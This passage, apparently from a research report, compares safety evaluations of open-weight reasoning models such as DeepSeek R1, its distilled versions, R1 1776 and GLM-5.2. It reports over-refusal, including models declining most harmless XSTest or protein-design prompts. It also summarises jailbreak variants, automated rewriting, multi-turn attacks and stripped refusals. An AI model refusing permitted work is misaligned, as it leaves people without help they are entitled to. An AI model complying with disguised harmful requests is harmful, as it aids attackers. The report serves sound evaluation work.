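| DeepSeek-V3, filter | 5.3 | 2.3 | −3.0 | 25.4 | 46.5 | 51.2 |
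| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 30.4 | +8.4 | 17.1 | 57.3 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 29.7 | +15.9 | 5.4 | 25.2 | 45.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | +15.5 | 3.6 | 21.9 | 51.9 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 9.0 | 12.1 | +3.1 | 50.4 | 79.8 | 8.1 |

Unfiltered R1 and GPT-4o were 3.2 points apart on direct questions, which could be chance with 560 distinct questions, and 55.5 points apart on variants. DeepSeek describes R1's safety without the filter as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, which is fair for direct questions but badly wrong for variants.

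V3 is a better comparison for R1 because DeepSeek built both from the same base model and tested both without a filter. R1's unsafe-answer rate was 7.6 percentage points higher than V3's on direct questions and 49.5 points higher on variants. Since neither model had a filter, the difference probably comes from how DeepSeek trained them after the base model. Being a reasoning model doesn't seem to be enough to cause it. OpenAI's o1 is also a reasoning model and had the lowest unsafe-answer rate of the other companies' models, though OpenAI's own filters may have helped.

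DeepSeek concludes that open-weight models have a worse problem with variants than closed models because local copies run without a filter. Its figures for R1 and V3 fit that conclusion, but its 29.7% for Qwen2.5 doesn't, since that is slightly better than GPT-4o's result and only slightly worse than Claude's.

The filter also reverses the sign of R1's gap. A tester who could reach R1 only through DeepSeek's service would have found fewer unsafe answers to variants than to direct questions, and might have concluded that the templates made R1 safer. Without the filter, the same templates raised the rate of unsafe answers by 60.7 points.

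### What the filter removes, and what it costs

The filter removed about two-thirds of R1's unsafe answers to direct questions and 95% of its unsafe answers to variants. For V3, the shares were 70% and 94%. The filter may do better on variants because a long template contains more words that could match the keyword list, and because the first standard tells the reviewing model to expect manipulation. DeepSeek didn't test either explanation.

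The filter's effect on direct questions also varied by subject. Unsafe answers about crime fell from 28.9% to 6.6%, a 77% cut, while those about discrimination fell from 19.7% to 9.1%, a 54% cut. Requests about crime may use more distinctive words, which would make them easier to catch with keywords. Without the filter, R1 had the highest unsafe-answer rate on crime of any model in the comparison, so DeepSeek's claim that R1 handles questions about crime exceptionally well is true only when the filter is on.

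The filter can only withdraw R1's answers, not improve them. Only 8.4% of the filtered R1's responses to variants were safe replies, and most of the rest were rejections. With the same filter, V3 gave safe replies to 51.2% of variants, because it had written far more safe answers to begin with. The filtered R1 was therefore much less useful than the filtered V3 to a user with a legitimate question, although their unsafe-answer rates were only two percentage points apart.

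The filter withdrew some safe answers. On direct questions, it raised R1's rejections by 21.7 points but lowered unsafe answers by 16.7. If R1 wrote a similar mix of answers in both runs, the other 5 points were safe answers, nearly a quarter of everything the filter withdrew. On variants, the same calculation gives 3.8 points, which is a small part of what the filter withdrew but almost a third of the few safe answers R1 had written.

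These figures don't measure how often the model falsely refuses in ordinary use, because every question in the set was about a sensitive subject. DeepSeek also didn't test the templates with harmless questions, so the 87.3% rejection rate could mean that the filter detected harmful answers or that it detected the templates.

The results for V3 suggest that the filter reacts mostly to the answer, not the template. The filter raised rejections by 85.4 points for R1 and 37.6 points for V3, roughly in line with how many unsafe answers each model had written. If it reacted only to the templates, it should have withdrawn a similar share of both models' answers. It is still unknown how often the filter would withdraw a good answer to a harmless question in one of these templates.

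### The public benchmarks

DeepSeek also compared the models on six public test sets, scoring safety from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Only HarmBench has separate scores for the filtered and unfiltered models.

| Model | HarmBench, filter | HarmBench, no filter | Six-test average, filter | Six-test average, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, trace shown | 89.3 | 35.0 | 95.0 | 85.9 |
| R1, trace hidden | 96.3 | 58.0 | 96.0 | 89.7 |
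| V3 | 96.0 | 67.0 | 96.3 | 91.5 |

R1's HarmBench score falls by 54.3 points without the filter, but its average falls by only 9.1. DeepSeek calculated the unfiltered average by changing one score and leaving the other five as they were:

(97.5 + 96.6 + 96.2 + 95.3 + 94.8 + 35.0) ÷ 6 = 85.9

The average therefore hides most of the filter's effect. It is also unclear whether the five unchanged scores were measured with the filter on. DeepSeek took four of them from Stanford's HELM suite. In the HELM results that the Future of Life Institute collected, R1 scored 47 out of 100 on HarmBench, much closer to DeepSeek's unfiltered scores than to its filtered ones. HELM used a different judge, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but it probably tested R1 without DeepSeek's filter. If so, the "filtered" average of 95.0 consists mostly of unfiltered scores.

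On these benchmarks, DeepSeek counted every refusal by a filter as a safe response. A service that blocked every request would score 100 on HarmBench under this rule, so the score of 89.3 with the filter doesn't measure how many useful answers remained. DeepSeek also judged HarmBench responses with GPT-4o instead of the usual Llama 2 classifier, which Mazeika and colleagues used, because DeepSeek found the smaller model unreliable.

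DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result partly to requests for copyrighted text, such as the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which R1 didn't refuse. About a quarter of HarmBench's text requests concern copyright. If DeepSeek used this standard mix, those requests account for at most 25 of the 65 points that unfiltered R1 lost, and R1 failed more than half of the other requests. With the trace hidden, R1 lost 42 points, at least 17 of them on requests unrelated to copyright.

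### Fifty languages

DeepSeek then translated its own questions into 50 languages, using a language model with human corrections, for a total of 9,330 prompts. It translated the whole set into the most common languages and only a sample into the others. A safe answer earned 5 points, a rejection 4 and an unsafe answer 0, which works out as:

safety score = safe answers (%) + 0.8 × rejections (%)

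R1 scored 85.9% with the filter and 74.2% without it. V3 scored 86.5% with the filter and 75.3% without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88.3%, and GPT-4o scored 75.2%. On the original Chinese and English questions, the same formula gives R1 86.0% with the filter and 73.7% without it, so translation made almost no difference to its average. Unfiltered V3 fell from 80.8% on the original questions to 75.3% on the translated ones.

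Under this formula, a service that rejected every question would score 80%, higher than GPT-4o or either DeepSeek model without a filter. Part of the filter's 11.7-point benefit to R1 may therefore come from rejections that contain no information for the user.

DeepSeek counts a language as high-risk if a model scores below 60% in it. Unfiltered R1 had no high-risk languages, V3 had one and GPT-4o had two. DeepSeek infers that R1 has no obvious weakness in any language. The results on direct questions support this, but DeepSeek reports no test that combined the translations with the templates, which had a far larger effect than translation did.

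### How far to trust the results

DeepSeek tested its own model, which is a reason to be careful with the favorable results. Self-testing matters less for the 85.9%, because a company has little reason to exaggerate how often its model gives unsafe answers. The report also appears in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the paper published in *Nature*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company added details about R1's safety in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers don't usually repeat the tests in a paper, however.

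A bigger problem is that DeepSeek changed the judge's instructions between the two runs. For the variants, it told GPT-4o to pay more attention to manipulative traps. A stricter judge would label more answers unsafe even if the answers were no worse, so some of R1's 60.7-point gap may come from the new instructions. GPT-4o agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time on the direct test, but DeepSeek gives no such figure for the variants. Still, the new instructions applied to every model's answers to the variants, so the change is unlikely to explain why R1 did so much worse than V3.

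It is also unclear whether the responses judged in the template test included R1's thinking trace. In the table of public benchmarks, "DeepSeek R1" with no qualifier means the trace was visible, and hiding it raised the unfiltered HarmBench score by 23 points. If the template test also included traces, some of the 85.9% may be cases where the trace was harmful but the final answer was safer. OpenAI hid o1's trace, so o1's rate would not include such cases. Even if 23 points of R1's rate came from traces alone, the remaining 63% would be far above V3's 36.4%.

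The comparison with other companies' models is uneven as well, because their results include the effect of any external filter. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an outside comparison, suggests that a block for policy violations played a crucial role in the results for OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek presumes that a strict filter caused many of o1's rejections, but it couldn't see inside OpenAI's service, and o1 may have refused many of the requests itself. R1 with its filter is the fairer match when comparing these models as services.

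DeepSeek's table doesn't fully support its written conclusion that adding the templates significantly raised both unsafe answers and rejections for all tested models. In the table, unsafe answers fell for both filtered models, and rejections fell for unfiltered R1. The only change common to all the models was a drop in the share of safe answers.

The low rate with the filter was also measured only on a fixed set of templates. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a commentary on the *Nature* paper, calls the safety evaluation thorough but objects that it was entirely static, meaning nobody read a rejection and tried something else. The 4.3% is an average over many templates, and DeepSeek doesn't report the rate for the most effective one.

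An unsafe-answer rate doesn't measure how dangerous the answers are, either. DeepSeek warns that R1's reasoning can make harmful plans more workable. An unsafe answer from R1 may therefore do more harm than one from an older model, even though both count equally in the rate.

None of these problems seems large enough to overturn the main result, but the exact size of R1's gap is much less certain.

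### Later DeepSeek models

The models in this comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, and DeepSeek has since replaced its model several times, including with V3.2 in December 2025. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety evaluations in V3.2's documentation, but noted that the company may have run some without publishing them.

V4 followed in April 2026, in a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters and a smaller Flash version. The model card from DeepSeek (2026) describes V4's design, license and training data but gives no safety results. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists sections on Chinese writing, search and office work in its contents, but none on safety. As with R1, DeepSeek offers V4 through its own programming interface and as downloadable weights, but neither document compares the model's safety through the interface with that of the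 downloaded weights.

DeepSeek's newest version is an October 2026 update to V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model with 552 billion parameters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 tests on it, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The tests measured how the model behaves as an agent, such as whether it accepts being shut down, not how often it refuses harmful requests. Fangcun used only DeepSeek's public interface, so its results can't show whether a behavior comes from the model or from any filter around it. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, the group's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, argues that safety training isn't enough and that models also need external monitoring while they run.

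One outside study, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), compares a later DeepSeek model, V3.2, with and without external safeguards, though in a very different setting. The model planned a robot's actions and faced five kinds of attack. Malicious instructions led to the harmful outcome 41.91% of the time on average without a safeguard and 15.07% with the best one, a reduction of about 64%. The study also used 300 safe instructions to measure how often the safeguards blocked harmless work, a control that DeepSeek's template test lacked.

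## Reasoning models with safety training added, lost or removed

When DeepSeek tested R1 "without the filter", it removed only the software around the model, and R1 kept its safety tuning. Other comparisons use "unfiltered" or "uncensored" for models that lack something other than that software, and how useful a refusal test is depends on what is missing.

| What is missing | Example | What a refusal test can show | What it can't show |
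|---|---|---|---|
| The external filter | R1 as downloaded | How often the weights alone refuse | What users of the company's own service get |
| Most safety tuning | Small models trained to reason like R1 | How rarely the model declines | Whether its harmful help would work |
| All refusals, removed on purpose | A stripped model | Whether the removal worked | How dangerous the answers are |
| Political refusals | A copy of R1 retrained to discuss Chinese politics | Whether it still refuses harmful requests | Whether it answers political questions, unless the test includes some |
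| Filtering of the training data | A model that has read detailed texts on dangerous biology | Whether it declines to share what it knows | How much it knows |

One model can fit several rows. For example, a copy of R1 with its refusals removed, run on a home computer, also lacks the company's filter.

### What distillation did to refusals

DeepSeek released six smaller reasoning models alongside R1. It made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples to copy R1's way of reasoning, a process called distillation. The largest came from Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model that Meta had already safety-tuned. Comparing it with the original Llama shows how distillation changed the model's refusals.

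*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison and also tested R1, V3 and OpenAI's o3-mini, a closed reasoning model. The tests used 5,694 requests based on laws and company policies, 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, 500 involving harmful code, and 200 conversations in which the model was told to trick another model with phishing messages. A separate set had 810 disguised requests. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, with GPT-4o as the judge. For phishing, it gives the percentage of conversations in which the model attempted an attack.

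| Model | Laws and policies | Cyberattacks | Harmful code | Phishing | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 72.9 | 29.6 | 96.0 | 82.1 |
| R1 distilled, 70B | 54.0 | 77.7 | 56.8 | 100.0 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.2 | 85.4 | 17.8 | 100.0 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.4 | 92.6 | 50.4 | 100.0 | 73.9 |
| o3-mini | 29.9 | 19.1 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 56.6 |

OpenAI's model did best on every set, although it still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the disguised requests. Zhou and colleagues caution that OpenAI's safety mechanisms are opaque, so they can't tell how much of the lead comes from the model itself. OpenAI's model also refused slightly more of XSTest's harmless prompts: 7.2%, compared with 2.0% to 4.4% for the others.

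The distilled model did worse than Llama on the first four sets, especially on harmful code, but better on the disguised requests. The paper's early abstract lists the distilled model's weaker safety among four main findings, as does the abstract that Zhou and colleagues published with the conference version in December 2025. The latest posted text, from November 2025, keeps the result in the body but drops it from the abstract, which instead reports that reasoning models do think about safety but that this thinking often fails under attack. That text also adds two reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini 2.5, to the attack tests. Dropping the finding from the abstract makes sense, since the body's claim that the distilled model was consistently less safe doesn't fit the paper's own results.

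R1 also did better than V3 on the disguised requests, by 10.7 points. But in DeepSeek's template test, unfiltered R1 had done far worse than V3. The two tests used different disguises and gave the judge different instructions, and either difference could matter. DeepSeek's test is therefore not enough to conclude that learning to reason makes a model weaker against disguised requests in general.

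According to Zhou and colleagues, R1's thinking trace usually determines whether it refuses. If the trace includes the conclusion that a request is unsafe, R1 refuses. When disguised requests succeeded, the trace sometimes never mentioned the danger. In other cases it did, but R1 accepted the user's cover story or followed the instructions anyway.

The traces were less safe than the answers on all four sets where the researchers graded both. For R1, the difference was about 3 points on policy requests and cyberattacks, 10.7 on harmful code and 14.3 on disguised requests, where 33.2% of answers and 18.9% of traces were safe. (The paper's main attack results imply 26.1% for R1's answers, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.) Some traces worked through harmful details before reaching a refusal. Others only mentioned general information while exploring safer ways to help, which is much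 less serious. Judges also tend to be less accurate on traces, so the smaller differences may not be real.

Reasoning seems to make the unsafe answers more useful too. Zhou and colleagues used two automated scorers to rate how helpful the answers were on questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely. R1 scored higher than V3, and the distilled model higher than Llama. R1 was also the most persuasive model in the phishing test, averaging 2.89 out of 5 for social skills against V3's 2.17. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because automated scorers may favor long, well-organized answers whether or not they would work, and the phishing grader was Llama 3.3, one of the models tested.

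The smaller distilled models show a clearer pattern. Wang, Tu and colleagues (*STAR-1*, 2026) tested five of them, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, alongside safety-tuned versions of the models they came from. They also retrained each distilled model on STAR-1, a data set of 1,000 safety examples. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over the five sizes.

| Test set | Safety-tuned chat models | Distilled reasoning models | Distilled models after STAR-1 |
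|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (313 plain requests) | 3.0 | 48.8 | 1.5 |
| JailbreakBench (100 plain requests) | 3.8 | 57.8 | 1.8 |
| WildChat (370 prompts from real users) | 21.1 | 32.6 | 11.1 |
| WildJailbreak (250 disguised requests) | 34.7 | 45.0 | 9.7 |

The distilled models were about 46 points worse than the chat models on StrongREJECT's plain requests but only 10 points worse on disguised ones. The chat models already failed on a third of the disguised requests, so there was less room for the distilled models to do worse. A direct test therefore overstates how much safer the chat models were when a user was willing to reword a request.

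Some of these small distilled models may never have learned to refuse, so it may be wrong to say they "lost" their refusals. This is because the chat models are safety-tuned relatives of the models DeepSeek started from, and not necessarily the same models. The 70-billion-parameter model is a better example of a model losing its refusals.

### Putting refusals back

Wang and colleagues began with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 public sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, and the researchers wrote a safety policy for each category. They gave R1 each request with the policy for its category, and R1 wrote a thinking trace and an answer. GPT-4o then scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Of the 2,368 that got full marks on all three, the researchers chose 1,000, balancing subjects and sources.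 Training an 8-billion-parameter model on these took 45 minutes on eight GPUs.

The paper reports an average safety gain of 40 percentage points, with the share of safe answers across the four test sets rising from about 54% to 94%. The gain was 47 points on StrongREJECT and 35 on disguised requests. On every set, the retrained models were safer on average than the chat models. Some of the training requests came from public test sets such as HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, so they may resemble the plain requests in the evaluation. This resemblance is less likely to explain the gain on WildJailbreak, which Wang and colleagues chose as a harder and less familiar test.

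Removing the thinking traces from the training data lowered safety by 36 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but by only 5 for the 8-billion one. Ordinary chat models, by contrast, became safer when the examples contained only answers. An earlier data set of 40,000 examples with traces, from *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), worked less well than Wang and colleagues' set on the two models where they compared them. The quality of the examples seems to have mattered more than their number.

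On five tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, average scores fell by only 1.1 points. The 7-billion-parameter model lost the most, 3.0 points, and the largest model gained 1.3. False refusals were a bigger problem. In a follow-up, two of the models answered only 68.9% of XSTest's borderline but harmless prompts. Adding up to 915 harmless examples to the training data raised this to 78.1%, but safe answers to harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

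In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) retrained the same five distilled models with a simpler method. They told R1 to refuse whenever it noticed a clear risk, kept only the refusals, and trained the models on 15,000 of them. One third of these were responses to disguised requests. The researchers then sent each model StrongREJECT's requests in plain form, after an automated search had rewritten them, and with persuasive wording. Each cell gives the figures before and after retraining. Lower StrongREJECT scores are safer. The last two columns use XSTest, and a higher Youden's J is better.

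| Model size | Plain | Automated rewriting | Persuasion | Refuses harmless prompts | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.01 | 18.0% → 72.0% | 0.18 → 0.14 |
| 7B | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.11 | 0.58 → 0.02 | 8.4% → 88.8% | 0.27 → 0.09 |
| 8B | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.71 → 0.25 | 0.63 → 0.01 | 6.8% → 35.6% | 0.18 → 0.51 |
| 14B | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.72 → 0.15 | 0.59 → 0.07 | 4.8% → 23.6% | 0.20 → 0.63 |
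| 32B | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 0.61 → 0.10 | 4.8% → 18.8% | 0.22 → 0.62 |

Before retraining, the larger models looked safer on plain requests and less safe after automated rewriting. A direct test would have ranked the five models in exactly the reverse of their order of safety against a user with a rewriting tool. QwQ-32B, which Zhang and colleagues tested for comparison, is a more extreme case, scoring 0.04 on plain requests, 0.75 on rewritten ones and 0.66 on persuasive ones.

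After retraining, all five models had a perfect score on the plain requests, so the direct test no longer showed any difference between them. The 32-billion-parameter model still scored 0.27 on automatically rewritten versions of the requests. It also fully complied with 31.8% of harmful prompts taken from real users' chats, down from 49.8% before retraining.

The 7-billion-parameter model refused 98% of XSTest's unsafe prompts but also 88.8% of the harmless ones, so it had mostly learned to refuse anything that sounded dangerous. Given those figures, it is hard to accept Zhang and colleagues' description of the rise in false refusals as slight. Retraining made the two smallest models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as measured by Youden's J, and made the three larger models much better. The researchers suspect that a lack of harmless examples in the training data caused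 the false refusals, and the follow-up to STAR-1 supports this.

The paper also claims no loss of general ability, but its average includes a test of truthfulness on which every model improved by 3 to 8 points. On the other four tests, which cover mathematics, science and coding, four of the five models lost between 0.8 and 1.9 points on average, and the 14-billion-parameter model gained 1.2. These losses are still small, close to STAR-1's.

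### Stripped models

Anyone who can change a model's weights can remove its refusals, as *Illusory Safety* (2025) demonstrated with the largest distilled R1 model. Directly testing a model whose refusals have been removed mostly shows whether the removal worked. The two such models in the counter-terrorism pilot complied with nearly every request, so the removal had worked almost completely.

Measuring the effect of stripping requires comparing each stripped model with its original, using the same prompts, settings and judge, because the stripped model's compliance alone doesn't show how much changed. If the original already complied with 80% of requests, as some distilled models did, stripping it would make little practical difference. The comparison should also include tests of ordinary ability, because changing the weights can damage a model. A stripped model may agree to everything but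 give worse answers than the original would have given if it had not refused.

### Political refusals

R1 also avoids questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive. The search company Perplexity retrained it to answer them and released the result as R1 1776, an open-weight reasoning model. According to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on factual answers to 40,000 prompts about them. R1 censored about 85% of its answers to 1,000 test prompts, and R1 1776 censored none. DeepSeek-V3 censored about 73%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5% and GPT-4o 0%.

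For these percentages, human and AI judges looked for evasive or overly sanitized answers on sensitive subjects, according to Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*. The percentages are therefore not refusal rates for harmful requests, and a smooth answer that avoided the question could count as censored. Perplexity was testing its own product and didn't specify how it combined the human and AI judgments.

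In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) separated political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. They first examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese topics. OpenAI's o3-mini refused about 83% of them, because many were harmful requests that only happened to involve China. A high refusal rate on that set would therefore be weak evidence of political censorship.

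The researchers then built their own set from questions on 96 sensitive topics. They discarded any question that one of three other models flagged as unsafe and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 explicitly refused only 2.7% of these. For the other 97.3%, it skipped its thinking trace and gave a stock answer favorable to China. A judge that looked only for refusals would have missed nearly all the censorship.

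On the same prompts, V3 censored 13.4%, the six distilled models 0.3% or less, and R1 1776 none. Because the researchers had selected prompts that R1 censored, these figures exaggerate the differences between R1 and the other models. Even so, on a separate set with 30 new questions per topic, R1 censored every question on 66 of the 96 topics.

The smaller distilled models still refused a good share of harmful requests but hardly any of the political questions, which shows that safety and political refusals don't always occur together. R1 1776 is probably another example. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched automatically for topics that a model refuses, counting a topic as refused if at least half of about six requests for help with it failed. A 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 still refused on cybersecurity, human trafficking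 and fraud. Its safety refusals may still have weakened in the retraining, because a topic can meet the one-half threshold even after its refusal rate has fallen a lot.

Rager and colleagues also found that political refusals returned in a compressed copy of R1 1776, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory. Many people run compressed copies at home, so test results for the full model may not apply to the one they use. Rager and colleagues found political refusals in the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 as well, although Naseh and colleagues had found almost none there. The most likely reason is that a search designed to find refusals finds cases that a fixed list of questions misses.

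Training a model to refuse on one topic can also make it refuse on others. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and trained a small Qwen model on them. The model then censored its answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan, and also censored answers on other Chinese political topics. Its mathematics and science scores stayed about the same. Since 30 examples can have this effect, it isn't surprising that RealSafe-R1's small models learned to refuse harmless prompts after training on 15,000 refusals.

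Removing the refusals didn't guarantee accurate answers. Naseh and colleagues compared 600 of R1 1776's answers with answers they had managed to get from the original R1. Two AI judges rated the original's answers as more accurate, one in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

### Willingness and ability

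A model can agree to a dangerous request but lack the ability to give useful help. In a hypothetical example, two open-weight models each get 100 requests for help with a biological weapon. Model A refuses 95 and gives accurate, usable help with the other 5. Model B refuses 20 and tries to help with the other 80, but only 4 of its answers are usable. Model B does far worse on a refusal test, although both models give about the same amount of usable help.

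If someone removes the refusals from both models, the order could reverse. Model A might give usable help with nearly all 100 requests, and Model B with about 5. The knowledge in the weights therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for one available only through its developer's service, because removing refusals is easier than adding knowledge.

Developers can limit that knowledge by removing dangerous material before the main training run. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models, on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the subject but were no less capable in other areas. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. However, they could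 still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web.

OpenAI took a similar approach with gpt-oss, its open-weight reasoning models. It filtered some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material out of the training data. Before release, it also trained copies of the models to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even these did not reach the "high" capability level in its own safety framework. This tested what the models were able to do, which a refusal test can't measure.

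In the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe answers to disguised weapons requests at a high rate. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because the answers are good evidence that the model was willing to help but weak evidence that it was able to.

Ability tests have the opposite weakness. A model that refuses the questions can look ignorant, so testers need a version that will answer. They also need questions hard enough to distinguish expertise from what a web search would turn up. These tests also don't measure how the model would respond to an ordinary user's request, because most people will use it with its refusals in place.

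## Independent tests of newer open-weight models

DeepSeek's figures for R1 came from its own tests. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an outside evaluation of three DeepSeek models (the original R1, the May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four US models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and the open-weight gpt-oss). When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

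*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports ranges from the same evaluation of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek under public variants and 5% to 12% for the US models. The 94% falls just below the DeepSeek range, so the two accounts probably cover different sets of models or variants. Both DeepSeek figures are in line with the 85.9% that DeepSeek itself measured for R1 without a filter.

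Neither account gives R1-0528's rate on the same requests asked plainly, so we can't compare it with the 94%. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports both rates for a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model blocked every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three kinds of attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject. Under attack, the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its harmful answers probably had real content.

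Maple and colleagues found the reverse for V4-Pro, but their figure is an average over eleven well-known attacks. V4-Pro may resist most familiar attacks and still fail against a few good ones.

### GLM-5.2 and openly malicious requests

Some of CAISI's reports on Chinese models don't include a refusal test. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 for ability and political censorship, and found that its answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro measured only ability and cost.

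CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also tested responses to harmful requests. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The evaluators wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, covering planning, attack code, sabotage and ways around common defences. Many cyber tasks can be legitimate, so each request clearly stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. CAISI sent the requests plainly, and then again with whichever of 30 public variants worked best on the model being tested.

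Model graders judged whether each answer was "fully compliant", and a second measure counted the relevant keywords in it, using a separate guide for each question. GLM-5.2 fully complied with few of the requests, with or without the best variant, which tended to make its answers less detailed. This can happen when a model accepts the role or format that a variant calls for but has less to offer on the substance.

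This result is very different from R1-0528's 94%, although CAISI may have used different requests and variants in 2025. GLM-5.2 had no filter, so the result is also good evidence that safety tuning alone can hold up reasonably well. CAISI calls the model "moderately robust" to public variants.

Thirty requests are too few to support a stronger claim. Even if a model failed on none of them, its true failure rate on similar requests could be as high as about 11%, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval. With three failures, a measured rate of 10%, the interval would run from about 3% to 26%. Two models could differ by ten points in such a test by chance alone.

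The requests in CAISI's cyber test were also single prompts, so its result doesn't cover a user who keeps the conversation going. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, attacked eight open-weight models with both single prompts and multi-turn conversations, and found serious weaknesses in every one.

### Tasks that state no malicious aim

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task supplies a version with a known flaw of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that uses the flaw to attack a system. It works as an agent, running tools and reacting to the results over up to 300 messages. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it began to refuse or a safeguard blocked it, and found that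 GLM-5.2 never refused.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks. This is also a small sample, but it puts the upper limit on the model's true refusal rate at about 28%, so GLM-5.2 almost certainly helps with most work of this kind.

The most likely explanation for the two results is that GLM-5.2 responds more to the user's stated purpose than to the work itself. The 30 requests included a malicious aim, while the exploit tasks didn't. But the tests also differed in form, since one had the model answer questions as a chatbot and the other had it read tool output as an agent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stated aim.

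A direct test made up only of openly malicious requests would have given GLM-5.2 a good score and missed its behavior on exploit tasks. Those tasks were plain requests for something that both a criminal and a security researcher might want, so such a test would have excluded them. Adding disguised variants of the malicious requests wouldn't have helped, because the exploit tasks weren't disguised.

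SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, got a similar result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark with it. The article doesn't give the number of tasks or their wording. If the tasks stated no harmful purpose, as in ExploitBench, SaferAI's finding is compatible with the cyber refusals CAISI recorded.

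Opus 4.7's refusals can also hinder legitimate work. Defenders build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is, and the model refused about three-quarters of harmless protein-design prompts in RefusalBench. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks that is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. They disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a permissive model, which refusal rates don't measure.

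On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than the US ones. Public variants often lowered the detail here too. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted as much as a correct one. The questions are also private, so outsiders can't easily judge how dangerous the answers might be.

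Moonshot's Kimi K3 behaved similarly on cyber tasks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested it and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also measures how successful those attempts were.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
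|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks where the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
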